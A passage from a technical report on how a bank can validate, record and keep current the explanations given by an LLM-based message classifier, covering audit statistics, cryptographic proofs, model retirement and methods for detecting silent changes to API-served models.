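These limits don't apply to the bank's own tests, because the bank can write and submit as many similar applications as it likes. If an outside auditor has the same freedom and can generate realistic applications inside the region, a standard bound shows that 738 of them are enough to estimate the local loss of one explanation to within 0.05, at 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the region or the number of features. At the earlier price of 1.84 cents per call, the 738 calls would cost about $14.

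Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access to the model can establish trust. For this check, being able to choose the queries would be enough to remove the main obstacle. Black-box access, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum for auditors, includes that ability.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports more encouraging results on a different question, which is whether an auditor can tell if a model is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode that might be a proxy for race. The auditor chooses inputs, and the company returns a label and an explanation for each. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the label in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

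Explanations can reduce this number sharply. For a linear model, a single counterfactual is enough. The closest input with a different label lies in the direction of the model's weights, so the auditor can tell whether the model uses the postcode by checking if it differs between the two inputs.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the label. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on average it needs far fewer queries:

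| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors show a similar gap between the worst and the average case. The least helpful anchors give no information beyond the labels, but on the census data, typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model.

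These savings are unlikely to carry over to a language model, because the auditor has to know in advance that the model is linear or a tree, and a language model is neither. The results also assume that the company tells the truth, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether it does, so the two papers are compatible. Honest explanations can make it easier to audit a model, but an auditor who has only decisions and explanations may be unable to tell whether the explanations are honest.

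Yadav and colleagues consider audits in which the company may lie. An auditor can check a counterfactual's label with one query, but confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard. The number of samples needed to check an anchor grows with the inverse square of the desired precision, while the number needed to test randomly for a sensitive feature grows only with the inverse. They conclude that an auditor who expects lies about anchors should ignore them and test the model directly. If the company answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, the auditor can't detect the substitution. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

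### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could replace some of that trust. It lets a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs. The company would first publish a *commitment*, a short code that binds it to the model's weights without disclosing them. With each decision it would send the label, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model and the agreed explainer. The applicant's software would check the proof. Yadav and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs as future work, to keep the model private during an audit.

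Such a proof would expose a company that made up its explanations or used a different model for them. The scheme would also have to fix the explainer's random choices in a way the company can't control. Otherwise, the company could run LIME repeatedly and send the explanation it liked best, with a valid proof.

The proof would not show that the explanation is faithful. For example, the leave-one-out scores for the customer's two grievances would still suggest that neither mattered, even with a valid proof. A company can also build a model that causes explainers to produce misleading explanations, and the proof would still be valid.

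As an API customer, the bank doesn't have the model's weights, so only the provider could produce the proof. For a large language model, this takes far more computation than producing the answer. A digital signature would take far less. If the provider signed each response together with the input and the model version, the bank could not alter the answers it reports to an auditor. The auditor would still have to trust the provider, but the provider has less interest than the bank in the outcome of one loan application.

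### Who has to prove it

Cen and Alur compare the starting hypothesis of an audit to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the law presumes the bank's explanation true, a consumer group with a collection of decisions may never be able to disprove it. The bank, however, can test its claim for a few dollars, so requiring it to keep the results and show them on request would not be a heavy demand.

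In the EU, an authority could make that request. A person who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC wants people to ask for an explanation first and complain if it suggests a breach. The Omnibus also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through that authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several member states had still not appointed their authorities after the Omnibus passed.

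Counterfactuals are the explanations that an applicant has the best chance of checking. If the bank says it would have granted the loan had the applicant's income been £45,000, it could offer a form in which the applicant changes the income and resubmits the application as a test. Each test would cost the bank about two cents. The bank might need to limit tests so that people can't search for wording that gets any application approved. Applicants would also have to trust that the form used the same model and prompt as the original decision.

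## What can a company establish before deployment, and for how long?

Before launch, the bank could support a claim like this one:

> These results apply to Claude Fable 5.2 as served in early December 2026 with prompt version 7. The explanations, made by deleting phrases that staff had marked, correctly predicted the labels of rewritten messages for 294 of 300 randomly drawn English emails from personal customers. With 95% confidence, the explanations fail on fewer than 4% of such emails.

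The claim covers only the model, date, prompt version and explainer it names. It doesn't cover a later model, including a changed one under the same name, or a prompt with the labels in another order. The bank also can't use it to support LIME scores or the model's own account. The claim doesn't cover business customers or long letters, and an average over both could hide poor results on one of them, much as the average error of Burger's surrogates hid an error twice as large near the explained points. It doesn't cover typos either, which need a separate test.

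The claim also gives only a rate, so it doesn't show that any particular explanation is correct. If the bank sends 10,000 explanations a month and 2% are wrong, about 200 customers a month will receive a wrong one.

### A validation plan for the message classifier

The bank first fixes the model, the prompt, the settings and the rule for dividing a message into phrases. It then randomly samples 100 recent messages to choose an explainer and set the pass marks, and 300 others to keep for the final test.

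Suppose staff mark two phrases in each message, and the explanation states what happens to the label when either or both are missing. The model returns only labels, so the bank makes ten calls for each version of a message and takes the most common label.

| Step | What the bank does | Calls | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | Sends 30 of the first 100 messages unedited, 20 times each | 600 | None |
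| Explanations | Tries all four combinations of the two phrases in 300 messages | 12,000 | None |
| Deletion test | Removes an unrelated phrase of similar length from each | 3,000 | Label changes in at most 8 of 300 |
| Held-out test | Sends two rewrites of each, with one problem resolved and with both | 6,000 | Wrong prediction for at most 8 of 300 |
| Planted causes | Explains 50 messages whose labels a known rule alters | 2,000 | Finds the rule in all 50 |
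| Realistic edits | Corrects or rewords 200 of the messages and repeats the explanation | 8,000 | Explanation changes in at most 16 of 200 |

The 31,600 calls cost about $580 at the earlier price of 1.84 cents each. Staff also have to produce 600 rewrites, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each, so their time will probably cost more than the calls. If the service returned repeatable probabilities, one call per version would be enough, reducing the total to about 3,700 calls.

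Ten calls will sometimes give a misleading result for a version of a message. Suppose the model classifies a shortened message as a complaint 30% of the time. In about 5% of ten-call tests, it will do so six or more times, and the bank will record a failure that is due only to chance. The bank should decide beforehand to repeat every close result, whether it counts for or against the explainer, because repeating only the failures would make the explainer look better than it is.

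The planted rules should include one where either of two words is enough and one where both are necessary. Delaunay found that KernelSHAP recovered "either" rules more reliably from log-odds than from probabilities when the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but did worse on "both" rules. The small program described earlier, which alters the API's answers, can plant either kind. Fine-tuning a copy of the model is becoming harder because OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

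### How many messages are enough?

If explanations fail at a true rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent messages is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 messages, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure raises that limit to 1.6%, and eight raise it to just under 5%. If the bank allows up to eight failures, a pass therefore supports the claim "fewer than 5% fail". This standard is demanding, since an explainer that really fails on 2% of messages still has a 15% chance of exceeding eight failures.

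The bank also must not try several explainers on the final 300 messages and report only the best. An explainer with a true failure rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing by luck. With five such explainers, the chance that at least one passes is about 16%.

For rates further from zero, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the explanation changes after a small edit in 16 of 200 messages, the rate is 8% and the margin of error is about four points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 12%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,800 messages. Two explainers with rates of 8% and 12%, each tested on its own 200 messages, may be equally good.

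These formulas assume independent messages. If 80 of the 300 came from customers complaining about the same outage, they would amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests. The bank should sample across several months and keep only one message from each exchange.

A random sample also contains few rare cases. If 2% of messages are reports of suspected fraud, the sample of 300 would include about six. Even if the explanations passed on all six, the failure rate for fraud reports could be as high as 39%. The bank needs a separate sample of fraud reports. If the explanations passed on every report, a sample of 59 would put the upper bound on the failure rate below 5%, and a sample of 300 would put it below 1%. Finding 300 means going through about 15,000 messages. A keyword search is quicker but misses customers who describe fraud in unusual words, and their messages may also be the hardest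 to explain. The bank should report the results for this sample separately, or weight them by the true 2% share of fraud reports when it calculates an overall rate.

For the few decisions with the most serious consequences, the bank can test each explanation before sending it, rather than rely on a rate. This costs 74 cents per message, as calculated earlier.

### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they describe as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. The bank's entries could be short:

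| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output explained | Claude Fable 5.2; how often ten calls return the original label |
| R2. Units | Two phrases marked by staff |
| R3. Baseline | The message without either phrase |
| R4. Meaning of absence | Deletion |
| R5. Combinations tried | All four |
| R6. Mathematical guarantees | None; the explanation describes combinations and gives no scores |
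| R7. Sampling and uncertainty | Ten calls per version; measured noise floor |
| R8. Sanity check | Explainer run on a program with a different rule |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Failures on rewrites; changes after small edits |
| R10. Known weaknesses | Broken sentences; messages with three or more problems |

Two items require more access than the bank has. R1 includes the model's architecture and training data, which a provider might not disclose. R8 normally requires randomising the model's weights or training labels and checking that the explanation changes. The bank can instead run its explainer on a program that labels messages by an unrelated rule, such as their length. If the explanation still cites the double charge, the explainer isn't responding to the system it is supposed to explain.

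Sarpong and Commey's worked example, a credit-risk model with 14 inputs, shows how useful R10 can be. Under that item, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect. But they give only a faithfulness measure under R9, which also calls for a stability measure.

The checklist covers how someone calculated an attribution, so the bank also has to record what its own claim depends on: the test dates, the full prompt, how it chose the messages, the pass marks, and every response. It should store these records itself. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects and evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so a bank that kept its prompts or tests there would have had to move them.

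### Does a larger model make a safer choice?

Zhang and colleagues turned their Workday results into a guide for choosing a model:

| Tier | Models | Average flip rate | Relative cost | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | BERT and RoBERTa | 0.470 | 1 | Real-time results, for information only |
| Balanced | Decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.149 | 64 | Customer-facing systems |
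| Regulatory | Decoder with 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 636 | Audit and compliance |

The costs appear to be estimates from model size. Dividing 70 billion parameters by BERT's 110 million gives 636, and dividing 7 billion gives 64. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the costs as the cost per call multiplied by the number of calls that leave-one-out needs. An API customer pays per token and often doesn't know the model's size, so it should calculate its own costs.

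More seriously, the table ranks models by stability alone and doesn't report faithfulness or accuracy. A program that always highlighted the first word of a message would beat the regulatory tier on flip rate and cost. Zhang and colleagues themselves advise against choosing the largest model by default.

Their experience at Workday does support testing explanations separately from accuracy, because the smaller classifiers had met their accuracy thresholds before auditors objected to the classifiers' reasons. But the top tier costs ten times as much as the middle one and lowers the flip rate by less than seven points. That difference was measured on public datasets, with heavier edits than most customers make. The bank should first run the plan above on a cheaper model and pay for a larger one only if the cheaper one fails and the larger one passes.

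### When a validation expires

A validation holds at most until the provider retires the model. OpenAI shuts down the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. However, it announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, only three months before their shutdown.

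Customers can automatically read a model's announced shutdown date from the "shutdown_date" field in OpenAI's list of models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a company running a dated version of GPT-5 mini in production asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after that version was retired, because the apparent replacement cost more. OpenAI's retirement page gives both names the same shutdown date, so switching to the undated name would not avoid the retirement.

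OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. The bank should compare explanations too, since models that agree on labels can rely on different words. With six months' notice, the bank has time to repeat the whole plan on the new model.

The bank's own changes can end a validation sooner. Rewording an instruction, reordering the labels or adding a fourth label creates a different classifier, even if accuracy stays the same. New kinds of message also weaken the claim, even if the system doesn't change. Suppose the bank launches a savings app, and soon a tenth of its messages are about the app. If explanations fail on half of those messages and on 2% of the rest, the overall failure rate rises to 6.8%. Testing 50 recent messages every month would probably catch this, because at a 6.8% failure rate each test has about a 97% chance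 of finding at least one failure.

### The same name, a different system

A provider can also change the system without changing its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim *unbound* when nobody can tell from the system's name whether the claim still refers to the system that was tested. For example, after reports in late 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and US state attorneys general demanded changes, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one fixed the problem.

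They also tested whether OpenAI's identifiers could settle such questions. Some OpenAI responses include a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that served the request. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of a version's responses.

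A new fingerprint doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed, because it may reflect different hardware or software. Fingerprints also change too often for a bank to revalidate at each new one. OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer Responses API. Dated model names may be disappearing too. OpenAI's API reference lists one for GPT-5.5 but none for the GPT-6 models, so a bank using GPT-6 should at least record when it ran each test.

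Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger solution, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a code identifying the exact configuration. This would need the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that don't yet exist at commercial scale. For now, the bank has to look for changes in the answers.

### Detecting a changed model

The cheapest method needs log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods:

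S = average over tokens of | mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after |

The method tests whether S is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the responses between the two periods and recalculating S. On small open models, it usually detected a single step of fine-tuning. Sending one request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The team tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that many fingerprint changes have little effect on answers. However, the two studies covered different periods, and the tracking flagged only large, sudden shifts. The providers Lambda and Nebius replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

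When the API returns only text, the bank can use prompts on which two answers are almost tied. If g is the difference between their logits and T the temperature, the model picks the first of the two with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At a temperature of 1, a shift in g from 0 to 0.05 moves p only from 0.50 to 0.51. At a temperature of 0.01, the same shift moves p to 0.99, so a tiny change in the model makes one answer almost disappear. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) finds inputs like this, called *border inputs*, by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most of the services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

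Each later check sends five of these prompts three times. Three draws from a perfect tie all agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence, but agreement on all five would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model by an entirely different one.

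That method won't work as published for a bank using Claude Fable 5.2, because the bank can't lower the temperature or see the first token of the model's reasoning. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which needs only a model's final answers to prompts for arbitrary choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the counts work as a fingerprint. The method uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts for each of five questions with stored counts, then combines the results so that a very unusual result on one question can be enough to flag a mismatch.

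This method was designed to catch resellers that secretly serve a cheaper model. Across 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it distinguished nearly all pairs. The bank could use it to compare a service's current answers with its past ones, but the tests covered swaps between models, so nobody knows how well it would detect a small update. It can also raise an alarm when a setting has changed but the model hasn't.

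| Method | What the API must offer | Requests per check | Set-up | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1, every hour | None | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | Text at a temperature near zero | 15 | Under 1,500 requests on most services, plus 250 reference answers | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Fingerprints from arbitrary choices | Text | 250 | 5,000 requests | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |

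Fingerprinting would cost more on Claude Fable 5.2, up to $4.60 per check and $92 to set up if every call cost 1.84 cents. Frequent checks also need a strict threshold, because daily checks on an unchanged model would raise about 18 false alarms a year at the usual 5% level, but about one every three years at 0.1%.

An open model hosted by another company needs the same monitoring. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Model Equality Testing, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Several other tests are available:

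- Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a service with a copy of the model that the customer runs, which is possible only for open models.
- Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, rebuild the probabilities of a hosted model's answers by counting its replies to repeated requests.
- *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and covers 16 commercial endpoints.

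A dishonest provider could defeat such tests by recognising the test questions or, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes, by mixing answers from the right model with answers from a cheaper one. A bank that buys directly from the developer has more reason to worry about ordinary updates and faults than about such deception. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

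An alarm shows that the model's output changed, but the explanations may still be correct. The bank should keep 20 validated messages and repeat their explanations after each alarm, which takes 800 calls and costs about $15. If the change broke 10% of explanations, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 would fail. Repeating the 20 every month as well would catch some changes that the cheaper probes miss.

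### When the evidence is too weak

If the explanations fail the plan, the bank can weaken its claim or change how it makes the decision.

If the bank runs an open model on its own computers, it has a fixed version for as long as it keeps the files. It can also read the model's probabilities, use tools that need gradients or activations, and plant causes by fine-tuning. Delaunay found in his audit that models built to choose among fixed options were more accurate than the general models they were built from when both answered in a single pass at the same cost. But he cites work on financial decisions in which training such models on a narrow task lowered their general decision accuracy by 9 to 45 percentage points. An open model's explanations can be just as false as a closed one's, so the bank would have to run the plan again. After that, the validation wouldn't expire because of someone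 else's update.

A simpler classifier can solve the problem of faithfulness if its rule is short enough to read. Suppose staff record three facts about each message, and the bank uses the weights from the earlier planted-cause example as its actual rule:

log-odds of "complaint" = 2 × (double charge) + 1 × (unanswered emails) + 0.5 × (closed account) − 1.5

A message that mentions only the double charge scores 0.5, so the rule classifies it as a complaint, and the bank can state exactly why. The bank could not do this with a small neural network such as BERT.

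A simple rule is usually less accurate than the language model, because it ignores everything in the message except the three facts. The bank can measure the difference on the same 300 messages. It can also use the language model only to extract the facts, then apply the rule to decide. Nobody can fully explain how the model extracts them, but a customer who reads "we recorded that your emails were answered" can spot a mistake and correct it. For a loan decision, that may matter more than an accurate account of which words influenced the model.

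The last option is to let an employee decide, with the model only advising. The employee can give reasons and reconsider them, but these explain the decision only if the employee really makes it. The bank can test this by giving staff 100 messages with suggested labels, half of them deliberately wrong. If staff accept 40 of the 50 wrong labels, the model is still making most of the decisions, and the bank still has to explain the model. Reviewing 10,000 messages a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, so the bank would probably reserve employee review for loan refusals, fraud reports and messages that get different labels on repeated calls.
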